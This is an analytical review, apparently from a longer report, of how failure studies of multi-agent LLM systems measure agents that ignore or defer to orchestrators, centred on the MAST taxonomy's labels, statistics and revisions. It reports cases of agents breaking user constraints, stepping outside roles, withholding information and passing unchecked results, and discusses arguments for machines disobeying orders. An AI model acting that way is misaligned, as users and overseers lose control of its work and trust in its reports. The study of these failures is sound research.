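# When AI agents ignore the agents that coordinate them: what failure studies of multi-agent LLM systems have measured

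## Disregard, independence and deference: what has to be told apart

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent combines a large language model (a neural network that generates text) with a prompt that sets its role, a record of the conversation so far, and tools such as a web browser or code editor. Developers split a task among agents so that parts of it can run at the same time or each agent can specialise.

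Multi-agent LLM systems often fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the logs of many runs for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the study behind the MAST failure taxonomy. They found agents that break the terms of the task, ignore what other agents tell them and repeat steps they have already finished. Sometimes the cause is that agents act too independently. But the log looks much the same when an agent had good reason to depart from a bad instruction, or when it lost the message. Other runs fail because agents did exactly what a mistaken agent told them.

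In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work, assigns subtasks to other agents, called subagents, and collects the results. Some papers call a subagent a specialist or a delegate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a hub with spokes. Commercial products use it too. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode for developers, a root agent can start a tree of subagents and has to combine their responses into the final answer. An agent's peers are the other agents that have no authority over it. The trace is the full log of one run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

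### One run, and three things to disregard

In an invented example, a web shop charges its Canadian customers sales tax twice. The owner asks a multi-agent system to fix this on the condition that it leaves the database alone. The orchestrator plans for a search agent to find where the code adds the tax, an editing agent to remove one of the two additions, and a reviewer to run the shop's tests. The search agent reports that both the cart and the invoice add the tax. The orchestrator tells the editing agent to remove it from the cart. After the edit, the reviewer tells the editing agent that the cart page now shows a blank line where the tax used to be. The editing agent repairs the page, the orchestrator collects the results, and the owner gets an answer.

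Disregard means not acting on an instruction or input that the agent received, whatever the reason. The editing agent had three chances to do it:

- It could disregard the user's task specification, by changing a column in the database.
- It could disregard the orchestrator's instruction, by taking the tax out of the invoice instead of the cart.
- It could disregard a peer's input, by declaring the work finished while the blank line is still there.

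Instructions and peers' reports differ in authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a chain of command for the company's models, in which each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has an authority level that determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. A peer's report has no authority, so an agent that sets it aside has not disobeyed anyone, and all that matters is whether the report was correct.

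Instructions from the owner and the orchestrator can also conflict. If the orchestrator had told the editing agent to drop the tax column from the database, the agent would have had to disregard one of them, and the trace would contain a disregarded instruction either way. Whether an agent can detect such a conflict depends on its prompt. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system whose orchestrator creates subagents as the work requires, one subagent prompt has separate fields for the main agent's task, the context and the user's original question. The original question is included "for reference", and the guidelines direct the subagent to its own task. Many subagents get less information than that. Reid and colleagues note that delegates generally cannot see the full task.

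### Which departures are errors

An instruction is "right" here if following it would serve the user's task better than what the agent would otherwise do. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the instruction is right and whether the agent follows it.

| | The agent follows it | The agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is right | No error | Excess independence |
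| The instruction is wrong | Excess deference | No error |

Excess independence means departing from a correct instruction or input and making the result worse. Excess deference means following a wrong one when the agent had grounds to question it. Suppose the orchestrator had told the editing agent to strip the tax from the invoice, and the invoice file contained a comment warning that the refund code reads the tax from that line. An agent that deletes the line anyway has deferred too much. Without the comment, the agent would have no grounds to question the instruction, so the mistake would be the orchestrator's.

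A count of disobedience is not a count of errors, because some of the disobeyed instructions are wrong. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner orders it to go at a green light while a driver is running the red. The dog is right to disobey and stay put.

The table comes from research on people who take advice from AI systems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) lists the outcomes as correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective overriding and detrimental overriding. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the more common terms for the errors, over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. The table doesn't fit software agents perfectly, because a person with an adviser keeps the final decision, while a subagent usually has orders.

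There is direct evidence that the quality of the instruction matters for software agents too. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan in its prompt. The standard plan improved the agent's success at fixing software issues, but with a subpar plan it did worse than with no plan. The experimenters gave the plans to single agents, without an orchestrator, but a subagent with a bad plan in its prompt is in much the same position.

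The table leaves out one response, which is to stop and ask. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can pause at any step, report its progress, its uncertainty and whatever blocks it, and request changes from the orchestrator. The orchestrator then revises the subagent's set-up or ends its work. Without such a channel, a subagent given a doubtful instruction can only follow it or depart from it, and some of what looks like bad judgement in its trace may come from having no way to ask.

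### Failures with neither cause

Many runs fail without any error of independence or deference. The search agent may miss a third place in the code that adds the tax. The editing agent may try to follow its instruction but write a faulty line. In a long conversation, the owner's condition about the database may fall outside the text that the model can still process, so the agent breaks the condition without having rejected it.

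Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish deliberate refusal from cases in which the machine has no choice, such as a household robot that cannot fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty or the house has no food. A user cannot override that kind of non-compliance. Nor can an orchestrator, by giving stricter orders, get an agent to do a task when it lacks the necessary file, tool or skill.

Unlike a robot with a flat battery, a language model can miss an instruction that is in its prompt and that it is able to carry out. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model's compliance with a rule in its prompt is always probabilistic. The model is likely to follow a short, three-step recipe, but in a set of twenty or more rules, each further rule competes with the others for the model's attention, and past some point adding rules no longer increases compliance. Missing a rule in this way is disregard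 by the definition above. Calling it independence seems wrong, because the agent did not substitute its own judgement for the rule.

The fault can also lie in the instruction. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, lists vague assignments such as "help me think" or "check this" among the common failures of delegation, along with helpers whose responsibilities overlap. An instruction like "check this" is too vague to be right or wrong, so a subagent that responds with useless work has neither followed nor disregarded it.

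One run can mix these causes. Reid and colleagues construct a case in which a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a bar chart as 105 thousand. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent reorganises the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The first error is one of ability. The other three agents showed excess deference if they had something to check the forecast against, such as last year's sales figures. If they had nothing like that, they did their jobs properly on bad data.

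### How rare departures can cost as much as frequent obedience

Let q be the probability that an instruction is right, d the rate at which agents depart from right instructions, and f the rate at which they follow wrong ones. As shares of all instructions, the two errors are then:

- excess independence: q · d
- excess deference: (1 − q) · f

This assumes that the agents could have carried out every right instruction and had grounds to question every wrong one. Otherwise, the products are upper limits, because some of the failures included in them had neither cause.

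As an invented example, let q = 0.9, d = 0.1 and f = 0.8. Excess independence then comes to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of instructions and excess deference to 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The subagents accept four out of five wrong instructions and depart from only one right instruction in ten, but excess independence is still slightly more common because right instructions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. With a worse orchestrator, at q = 0.6, the same subagents produce 6% excess independence and 32% excess deference, so excess deference becomes the main problem.

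The rate at which agents follow instructions doesn't show how well they tell right instructions from wrong ones. In the first example, they follow 0.81 + 0.08 = 89% of all instructions, and agents that could always tell right from wrong would follow 90%. These agents comply about as often as they should, but they still get 17% of cases wrong because they follow some wrong instructions and ignore some right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an adviser too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to distinguish the cases where the adviser is the better guide. With the invented numbers here, nearly all of the loss is of the second kind.

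An 89% adherence rate is also compatible with error rates from 1%, if agents follow no wrong instructions, to 21%, if they follow every wrong one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a wider range for human decision-makers. When advice is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can be as low as 33.3% or as high as 100%. An adherence figure alone, such as the 82.7% of test cases in which specialists followed the orchestrator's plan in *OptAgent* (2026), therefore doesn't show how often agents follow wrong instructions or ignore right ones.

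An agent that is bad at telling right instructions from wrong ones can make fewer errors by obeying all of them. With q = 0.9, obeying everything would produce errors in 10% of cases, compared with the 17% above. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal analysis of a robot that takes orders from an imperfect human and infers the human's preferences from those orders. It defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and shows that a robot must sometimes disobey to do better than blind obedience. As the robot's estimate of the human's preferences converges on the truth, its obedience converges on the probability that an order is optimal, which in the notation above means a following rate of q with d and f both at zero. This result requires the robot to have a correct model of what the human might care about. A robot whose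 model lacks some of the relevant features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

All of these shares count every error equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Taking the tax out of the wrong module breaks the shop's refunds, while a blank line on the cart page only looks bad. Guo and colleagues therefore measure errors by the payoff they lose, and a full comparison of independence with deference would have to do the same.

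### What a trace leaves open

An annotator who finds disregard in a trace must also know two things before calling it excess independence. These are whether the instruction was right, which often requires knowing the correct solution to the task, and whether following it would have changed the outcome. Suppose the editing agent ignores the reviewer's correct report about the blank line, and the run fails because the search agent missed that third place where the code adds tax. Customers would have paid too much tax even if the editing agent had acted on the report. Cemri and colleagues also warn that similar surface behaviour, such as missing information, can come from an agent withholding something, ignoring it or losing the context.

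Compliance is just as hard to interpret. If a subagent follows a mistaken instruction but would have made the same mistake unprompted, its obedience did no harm. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the adviser and the decision-maker would have chosen differently, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies reliance by comparing people's decisions before and after they receive advice. A subagent normally starts from its instruction, so its trace contains no earlier decision to compare with.

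Automatic scoring can mistake refusals for excess deference. In one configuration that *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested, the scorer recorded 36 errors. It classified 33 of them as cases where the model carried out a directive that was cancelled, blocked or already complete, and two as cases where the model declined a valid one. Once the scoring took refusals into account, most of the 33 turned out to be replies that cited the directive while declining it.

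People who look for failures may also notice ignored instructions more easily than bad instructions that an agent followed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 13.0% of user-reported failures are violations of explicit instructions and another 11.5% are deviations from the expected course, while 0.5% are failures to adapt when circumstances changed. The users were complaining about their own agents, with no orchestrator involved. Agents may really depart from instructions that much more often than they stick to outdated plans. But users also notice a broken instruction at once, and they have less reason to blame an agent that followed a bad one.

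The evidence on multi-agent systems comes from five kinds of source. Researchers count disregard in labelled traces. Benchmarks with a known correct answer can help them estimate d, and they can measure f in controlled experiments by planting a wrong message. They also redesign systems to test whether changing who decides alters the outcome. Reports from systems in use show which failures people run into outside the laboratory.

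## How the MAST study labelled failures

Counts of how often agents disregard other agents in labelled traces start with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. MAST lists fourteen failure modes, which are types of error that a reader can mark in a trace. Six experts read about 150 traces to draw up the list, and three annotators tested whether they could apply it consistently. A language model then used it to label 1,642 traces. The percentages in the final paper come from these labels, so they depend on both the experts' choice of categories and how well the model applied them.

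### From 150 traces to a list of modes

The experts used grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers who use it derive their categories from the material, without starting from a hypothesis, and keep revising the categories as they read more.

Cemri and colleagues picked systems that differ in purpose and organisation, and tasks typical of each system's purpose. The annotators split the traces into segments, wrote a short description of each, and compared every new description with the earlier ones. They stopped when they found nothing new in further traces. Then they grouped the descriptions into failure modes, and the modes into categories.

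The 150 traces came from five open-source systems, with at least 30 traces from each:

- ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies. Their agents take roles such as engineer and reviewer, and write programs to order.
- HyperAgent repairs faults in existing code. A planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor.
- AppWorld handles errands that involve several online services. A supervisor directs agents that each specialise in one service, such as Gmail or Spotify.
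- AG2 is a toolkit for building agents, which the study ran on mathematics problems.

HyperAgent and AppWorld each have a clear orchestrator, while MetaGPT passes work from one role to the next in an assembly line. MAST uses a single failure mode for ignoring another agent's input, whether that agent is an orchestrator or a peer, so its percentages don't show how often agents ignored an orchestrator specifically.

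The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on them. If six annotators spent 20 hours each and no two read the same trace, that comes to 48 minutes per trace. In that time an annotator could notice an agent that repeats itself or breaks an explicit condition, but probably couldn't work out whether each instruction in the log was right.

### How well the labellers agreed

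Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave as many marks as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for MAST because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who rarely mark a mode as present will agree most of the time, even if they understand the definitions differently.

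In the first round, three annotators labelled five traces with a draft list of failure modes, and their kappa was only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote definitions, split some modes, and merged or dropped others, until they agreed on every mode in all five traces. Then they tested the revised list on new traces. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for the whole process, which took three rounds and 15 traces. That figure must describe only the later rounds, and so at most ten traces, because with 0.24 in the first round, even perfect agreement in the other two would bring the average to only 0.75.

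The study's list of failure modes got shorter during 2025. A workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories, one of them for "organizational breakdowns". Later versions have 14 modes in three categories.

An agreement of 0.88 is high, but the people who reached it had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements with one another. Readers with only the written definitions would probably agree less often. In a somewhat harder test, the human annotators reached 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two general-purpose systems that Cemri and colleagues had excluded when developing the list.

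The study used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to annotate the large dataset. The model's kappa against the human experts was 0.77. Its precision was 0.833 (the experts agreed with about five in six of the failures it marked), and its recall was 0.77 (it marked about three in four of the failures the experts had marked). *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, also cites an accuracy of 94% from the same validation.

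These four figures are consistent with each other, and they show why 94% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. They imply that the experts ticked about 16% of the boxes and o1 about 14%. Two labellers ticking boxes at random at those rates would agree on 74% of them, mostly because both had left them empty. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.77.

The same figures imply that o1 marks a failure mode as present in roughly 3% of the cases where the experts mark it absent. If that rate held for every mode, a mode that never occurred would still be marked in nearly 50 of 1,642 traces. The rate surely differs from mode to mode. An error of this size hardly matters for common modes, but it could account for much of the count for a rare one, such as ignoring another agent's input.

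Other language models have the same difficulty when labelling failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, gave three other judge models identical final responses and correct answers, and the judges disagreed about the finer categories of failure. They saw only how a run ended, whereas o1 had the trace. Newer judges may do better. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label a different class of error in a collection that includes 1,048 of the MAST traces. Two people reviewed 73 of the errors it marked. Both kept 64 of them, and none was rejected by both. The reviewers checked only errors the model had marked, so their review couldn't show how many it had missed.

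### The fourteen modes and their shares

The table gives each mode's share in the April 2025 version, which covered about 200 traces, and in the final version, which covers 1,642.

| Failure mode | What the annotator looks for | April 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (in April: specification issues) | | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 10.98% | 11.8% |
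| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for example by acting as another agent | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a finished step | 17.14% | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and falls back to an earlier state | 3.33% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that it is time to stop | 9.82% | 12.4% |
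| Inter-agent misalignment | | 36.94% | 32.3% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason and loses its progress | 2.33% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective | 7.15% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and doesn't share it | 1.66% | 0.8% |
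| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards, or barely considers, what another agent told it | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't fit its own reasoning | 13.98% | 13.2% |
| Task verification | | 21.30% | 23.5% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents check the result only in part, or not at all | 6.82% | 8.2% |
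| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check the result, but the check doesn't do its job | 6.66% | 9.1% |

The final paper gives information withholding as 0.80% in its figure and 0.85% in its text. The table uses 0.80%, which brings the category total to exactly 32.3%.

Step repetition, reasoning–action mismatch, missed termination conditions and disobeyed task specifications together account for 53.1% of the final total. Some of the fourteen modes cover agents that disobey instructions or ignore other agents, but none covers an agent that follows a bad instruction. An annotator who noticed such a case might mark it as incorrect verification or a failure to ask for clarification.

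The percentages are almost certainly shares of all the labels given out, so 11.8% is not the share of runs in which an agent broke the task specification. One trace can carry several labels, so shares of runs would have no reason to add up to 100%, and these do. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper confirms this. Cemri and colleagues count step repetition in 327 of 400 traces, but if its 15.7% were a share of all 1,642 traces, it would cover only about 258.

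In those 400 traces, step repetition appears in 82% of runs but makes up 15.7% of labels. The gap between the two figures depends on how many labels a typical run has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which applied MAST to its own set of runs, assigned an average of 2.9 modes per run. *Ask Your Advisor* avoids the gap by giving each failed run one primary mode in addition to the others, so each primary mode's share is a share of failed runs.

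A failure mode's share of labels can also change even if the failure occurs just as often. If developers stopped their agents from repeating steps, every other mode's share would rise, including that of ignored input, even if agents ignored one another as often as before.

### What changed between versions

Both sets of shares are still cited. For instance, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the April category totals more than a year after they came out.

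Each category's share changed by less than five percentage points. Nearly all of the fall in inter-agent misalignment comes from one mode, failure to ask for clarification, which fell from 11.65% to 6.8%. Missed termination conditions and incorrect verification each rose by about two and a half points, and every other mode changed by less than two.

For ignored input, however, a change of less than two percentage points is an elevenfold increase. All fourteen April percentages match whole-number counts out of 601 labels. On that total, the 0.17% for ignored input is a single label, which is why its share is so unstable. The 17.14% for step repetition is 103 labels, so that mode appeared in about half of the roughly 200 traces.

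The April paper also contains an older tally, in the figure that illustrates its method. The categories there account for 37.17%, 31.41% and 31.41% of labels, which matches counts out of 382. Ignored input accounts for 4.71%, or 18 labels. Across successive versions of the study, this mode, the closest to the popular picture of agents that don't listen to each other, went from 18 labels in 382 to one in 601, and then to 1.9% of a much larger total.

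The agents' behaviour probably did not change that much. Between April and the final version, the dataset grew about eightfold and took in more models and tasks. In April, labelling an agent as ignoring another also depended on fine distinctions. An agent that ignores another's warning and carries on could also be labelled as derailing the task or acting against its own reasoning, so a small change in how labellers separate these categories can greatly change the count for a rare failure mode. Anyone who cites the share of ignored input as evidence of how well agents take account of each other's input should say which version it comes from.

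### Limits of the counts

All seven systems are open-source frameworks, and the study ran them mostly on GPT-4o and models of similar age. The final dataset covers GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models. The shares therefore describe systems of 2024 and early 2025. Some failure modes may have become much rarer. For example, a model that can process longer texts should be less likely to lose the conversation history.

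The systems also worked on different benchmarks. In the April version, failure rates run from 41.0% for AG2 on olympiad mathematics to 86.7% for AppWorld on its own test set, and Cemri and colleagues warn that these rates aren't directly comparable. The mix of failures isn't directly comparable either. If AppWorld's runs tend to end too early, the cause could be its supervisor or the kind of task it receives, and comparing systems across benchmarks can't show which.

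Some failure modes tend to appear together, with pairwise correlations of up to 0.63, so two labels in one trace may record the same problem. For example, an agent that doesn't know when to stop will often repeat finished steps, and an annotator can mark both. Cemri and colleagues also found failure modes in runs that succeeded, so a label doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *Ask Your Advisor* accordingly does not treat its own MAST labels as causal attributions.

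One label can cover different faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors to where they entered a run and found that each MAST mode covered between 4 and 11 combinations of phase and domain. The incorrect verification mode included a checker that approved an invented fact, one that repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, and one that checked the solution to the wrong task after a garbled handover. In the terms of the previous section, the first checker may have deferred too much, while the third did its job but received bad data.

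MAST's failure modes describe what agents do, so none of them covers a fault in the software around the agents. In 25 Magentic-One runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the experimenters' script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Existing labels for these runs, from another dataset that researchers use to test methods of assigning blame, attribute the failure to the orchestrator in 4 runs and to another agent in the other 21.

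How far the list applies to other arrangements is also uncertain. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It argues that loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition require a shared process, and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Together these three modes make up 20.7% of MAST's final labels. The argument is convincing for resets of a shared conversation but less so for step repetition, since an agent working alone can repeat a step.

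Outside researchers can recheck only part of the data. *MASIF* kept 1,048 of the 1,642 MAST traces (about 64%), leaving out those without a verifiable correct outcome and those it couldn't reproduce. In the excluded traces, it would be hard to tell whether an agent was too independent or had good reason to depart from its instructions.

### Whether design matters more than the model

Cemri and colleagues conclude from their taxonomy that many failures come from how a system organises and coordinates its agents rather than from the limits of individual agents. They conjecture that better language models alone won't remove the full range of failures.

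"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" argues partly by analogy with human organisations. It cites Charles Perrow's work on accidents, which holds that an organisation of capable people can still fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed, and research on high-reliability organisations, which found that good design can prevent such failures. A team of skilled engineers can fail because nobody knows who signs off the work, and presumably a team of skilled language models can too.

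The MAST researchers also tested repairs to ChatDev and AG2. Rewriting the agents' roles or rearranging how the agents work together improved results in some cases, by up to 15.6% for ChatDev. Many failures remained, so the researchers concluded that small repairs are not enough and that systems need deeper structural changes.

The experiments support the claim that design matters, but they don't show that it matters more than the model. Showing that would require comparing runs with an improved design to runs with an improved model. The remaining failures could require a more thorough redesign, as Cemri and colleagues believe, or a model that is better at following the instructions it already has.

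The percentages don't show how many failures came from the system's design rather than from the model. The final version renamed the April version's "specification issues" category "system design issues" and kept the same five failure modes in it, so readers may take its 44.2% share to mean that 44% of failures are design faults. The category includes cases where an agent breaks a clearly stated requirement. In those cases, the designer may have done nothing wrong, and the model may have missed one rule among many. Counting them as design issues is an interpretation that assumes a good system would have caught the mistake.

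More seriously, MAST has no mode for ordinary reasoning errors. If an agent makes an arithmetic mistake, the annotator can only mark related failures, such as a check that missed it. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, added a category for the ability of a single agent, which includes reasoning errors and being misled by distractors, and another for error propagation. Across five language models, reasoning errors and error propagation dominated the failures.

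That result is a good reason to doubt that design is the larger cause, but the shares in *MAADBench* depend on its tasks, just as MAST's depend on the systems in its sample. *MAADBench* also assigned modes by a fixed rule from the error code of each failed action, without anyone reading the traces. Its error propagation category may include cases of excess deference.

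## How many labelled failures are disregard

Four of MAST's fourteen failure modes describe agents that didn't act on something they had received, though none means exactly "disregard". The narrowest count includes only disobeyed roles and ignored input from other agents. A wider count adds disobeyed task specifications, and the widest also adds task derailment. Cemri and colleagues published the individual shares but not these sums. Both are percentages of labels, not of runs.

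| Modes counted | April 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed role and ignored input | 0.67% | 3.4% |
| The same, plus disobeyed task specification | 11.65% | 15.2% |
| The same, plus task derailment | 18.80% | 22.6% |

Disregard makes up between one in thirty and more than one in five labels, depending on how it is counted. The narrow count is uncertain because in April it was based on only four labels. *Maat* (2026), which describes automatic checks on the work agents hand to one another, does not report frequencies for individual failure modes, to avoid mixing figures from different revisions of MAST.

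### Which modes belong in the count

Of the failure labels, ignored input best fits disregard. In the paper's example, an agent has to work out how long a painter needs to finish a building with 12 rooms when five are done and each room takes seven hours. It answers 14 hours. Another agent correctly answers 49. When the first agent reviews that solution, it rates its confidence at ten out of ten, criticises a subtraction, replaces it with the identical subtraction and agrees that the result is 49. It then gives 14 as its final answer.

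The agent had the right answer from a peer and did worse by not using it, which makes this excess independence. But an agent that confirms 49 and then answers 14 has failed to notice that it holds two answers, and isn't really backing its own judgement over a peer's. The example also comes from a peer-review system that isn't among the seven in the dataset.

Disobeyed role also counts as disregard, because the system's designer assigns the role and an agent that steps outside it disregards an instruction. But this can happen without another agent telling it anything, and an agent that does more than its role requires may do no harm.

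Whether to count disobeyed task specifications as disregard matters most, because that mode supplies 11.8 of the 15.2 points in the middle row. The user's conditions are instructions that the agents received, so breaking one is disregard. But annotators also use this label for work that agents left unfinished. They applied it to a MetaGPT run in which the task was to implement chess, and the program had movement rules only for pawns and a comment marking where the rules for the other pieces should go. Cemri and colleagues name three deeper causes for such labels, none of which is an agent choosing to override its instructions: the way the system divides roles and work, a poorly written prompt from the user, and the limits of the model.

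Annotators also applied the label to some successful runs. Cemri and colleagues give separate percentages for successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, which are consistent with 30 runs of each system. If so, annotators marked a disobeyed specification in four of 12 successful MetaGPT runs and three of 18 failed ones. For ChatDev, they marked it in two of ten successful runs and five of 20 failed ones. These numbers are too small to compare rates, but some of the disregard clearly did not stop the system from completing its task. The annotators found no disobeyed role or ignored input in any of the 60 runs.

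Task derailment is the weakest candidate for disregard. In a typical case, AG2 agents were asked how many people Courtney said had attended a concert. The question gave the answer, 48, but the agents calculated how many people she had overstated the audience by and answered 8. They departed from the objective, but there is no sign that they preferred the other question or that anyone tried to correct them. They seem to have misunderstood the question, so 15.2%, which excludes task derailment, is a better upper figure for disregard than 22.6%.

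Failure to ask for clarification (6.8%) could arguably count as disregard too. In AppWorld, the agents for each online service are instructed to ask the supervisor when something is unclear, so an agent that guesses has disregarded an instruction. Most of the other systems gave no such instruction, as far as the paper describes them. Even the paper's AppWorld example doesn't fit, because the Spotify agent did ask for an access token, and the supervisor looked for one among the user's passwords.

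### Disobeyed orchestrators have no mode of their own

The task specification usually comes from the user, so the 11.8% doesn't measure how often subagents disobey an orchestrator. HyperAgent's Planner sends each subagent a message with some background and a request. If a subagent ignores the request, an annotator could plausibly mark this as ignored input, a disobeyed specification or task derailment.

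Ignored input also includes orchestrators that don't use what their subagents report. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* calls this "delegation without integration" and pairs it with ignored input in MAST. Some unknown part of the 1.9% consists of this failure, which is the reverse of a subagent ignoring its orchestrator. The paper's taxonomy also marks certain MAST modes as changing their meaning when agents work for different people, because the same act can be faithful to one person and a failure for another.

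*AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, comes closer to providing what is missing. Its categories include failure to follow "required directions or the agreed plan", and its annotators assign one category to the critical step of a run instead of marking everything that went wrong. But this category doesn't distinguish a user's directions from an orchestrator's plan.

### Accepting a bad message has no mode either

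Cemri and colleagues released their annotator as a software library, with a three-line sample trace to show how to use it. In the trace, one agent needs the sum of 1 and 1. A second agent tells it that the answer is 3, and the first thanks it and declares the task complete.

This is a small example of excess deference, since any agent has grounds to question such an answer. An annotator using MAST's list can only mark it as a skipped or badly done check. If the second agent had answered 2 and the first had insisted on 3, the annotator could have marked ignored input, a label that describes the behaviour directly. The labels therefore provide a count of agents that wrongly reject a message but not of agents that wrongly accept one, regardless of which is more common.

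*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran into this gap when it tried to match three forecasting failures to MAST:

- In one case, criticism from peers made a correct minority view disappear. The paper files this as a breakdown of communication, although the message had arrived and had too much effect.
- In another, agents working in sequence ended with a confident probability because the later ones didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This goes under inadequate checking.
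- In the last, agents drifted towards a midpoint as they tried to agree. The paper finds no clean match and suggests mode 2.4, which it describes as agents falling out of step with one another. In the published taxonomy, mode 2.4 is information withholding.

All three look like agents giving too much weight to other agents, and they end up in different places.

Deference might be labelled as incorrect verification, missing or incomplete verification, or failure to ask for clarification. The first two make up 17.3% of labels, and the third brings the total to 24.1%, slightly more than the widest count of disregard. But much of that total has nothing to do with deference. In one AG2 run, an agent looking for a missing quiz score made its own arithmetic error, dividing by ten quizzes instead of nine, and nobody checked. The total is not an upper limit on deference either, because annotators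 can leave deference unlabelled, as they did in one of the cases below.

A system's architecture also affects which categories its failures fall into. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the system design and inter-agent categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification. This pattern would be consistent with an engineer agent in MetaGPT's assembly line accepting a flawed design without question. Cemri and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that ChatDev has separate testing and review phases, but the labels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

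### Three cases

Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game, in which players guess a daily five-letter word. The program it wrote took its words from a fixed list, which was reasonable because the prompt hadn't ruled that out. The researchers then asked for a game that picks a new word at random each day without using a fixed word bank. ChatDev again used a fixed list, and the code had new errors.

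The second program did disregard the user's specification. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the system is designed to interpret specifications, and nothing in their account suggests that an agent considered the condition and overruled it. The programmer agent may have had no other source of words, such as an online dictionary, and written what it could. It may also have deferred to another agent. ChatDev's agents design a program before they code it, so if an earlier agent had settled on a word list, the programmer may have followed that decision against the user's wishes. It seems most likely, though, that the programmer neither overruled the user nor deferred to another agent.

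The other two cases come from a single HyperAgent run to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. In HyperAgent, the Navigator subagent finds relevant code and the Editor changes it. While searching, the Navigator wrote out an example of a possible fix. It then sent the Planner only the code snippets it had found.

The annotators gave this run two labels, disobeyed role and information withholding. They explain that nobody had required the Navigator to think about solutions, and that it didn't pass its solution on. These complaints conflict, because a Navigator that kept strictly to its role would have had no solution to withhold, and this one did its job by sending only snippets. Thinking of a fix did no harm, so it wasn't excess independence. It would be excess deference if the Navigator held back the fix because of its role, but the log doesn't show that. The log records the Navigator's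 internal reasoning separately from its message to the Planner, and the fix may simply have been lost between the two. Neither independence nor deference therefore explains why the run lost some useful information.

The Navigator did the same thing in other runs, but the annotators labelled it differently. In a second Matplotlib run, it again kept a proposed solution to itself, and the annotators marked disobeyed role, step repetition and conversation reset, but not information withholding. In a run on the code checker Pylint, the Navigator worked out a complete fix but again sent only code, and the Planner then proposed to investigate how to change the error handling. The annotators marked this as a mismatch between reasoning and action. The same behaviour therefore adds to the narrow count of disregard in two runs but not in the third. Reasoning–action mismatch makes up 13.2% of all labels,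 nearly four times the narrow count's 3.4%, so even a few labelling choices like this could change the narrow count noticeably.

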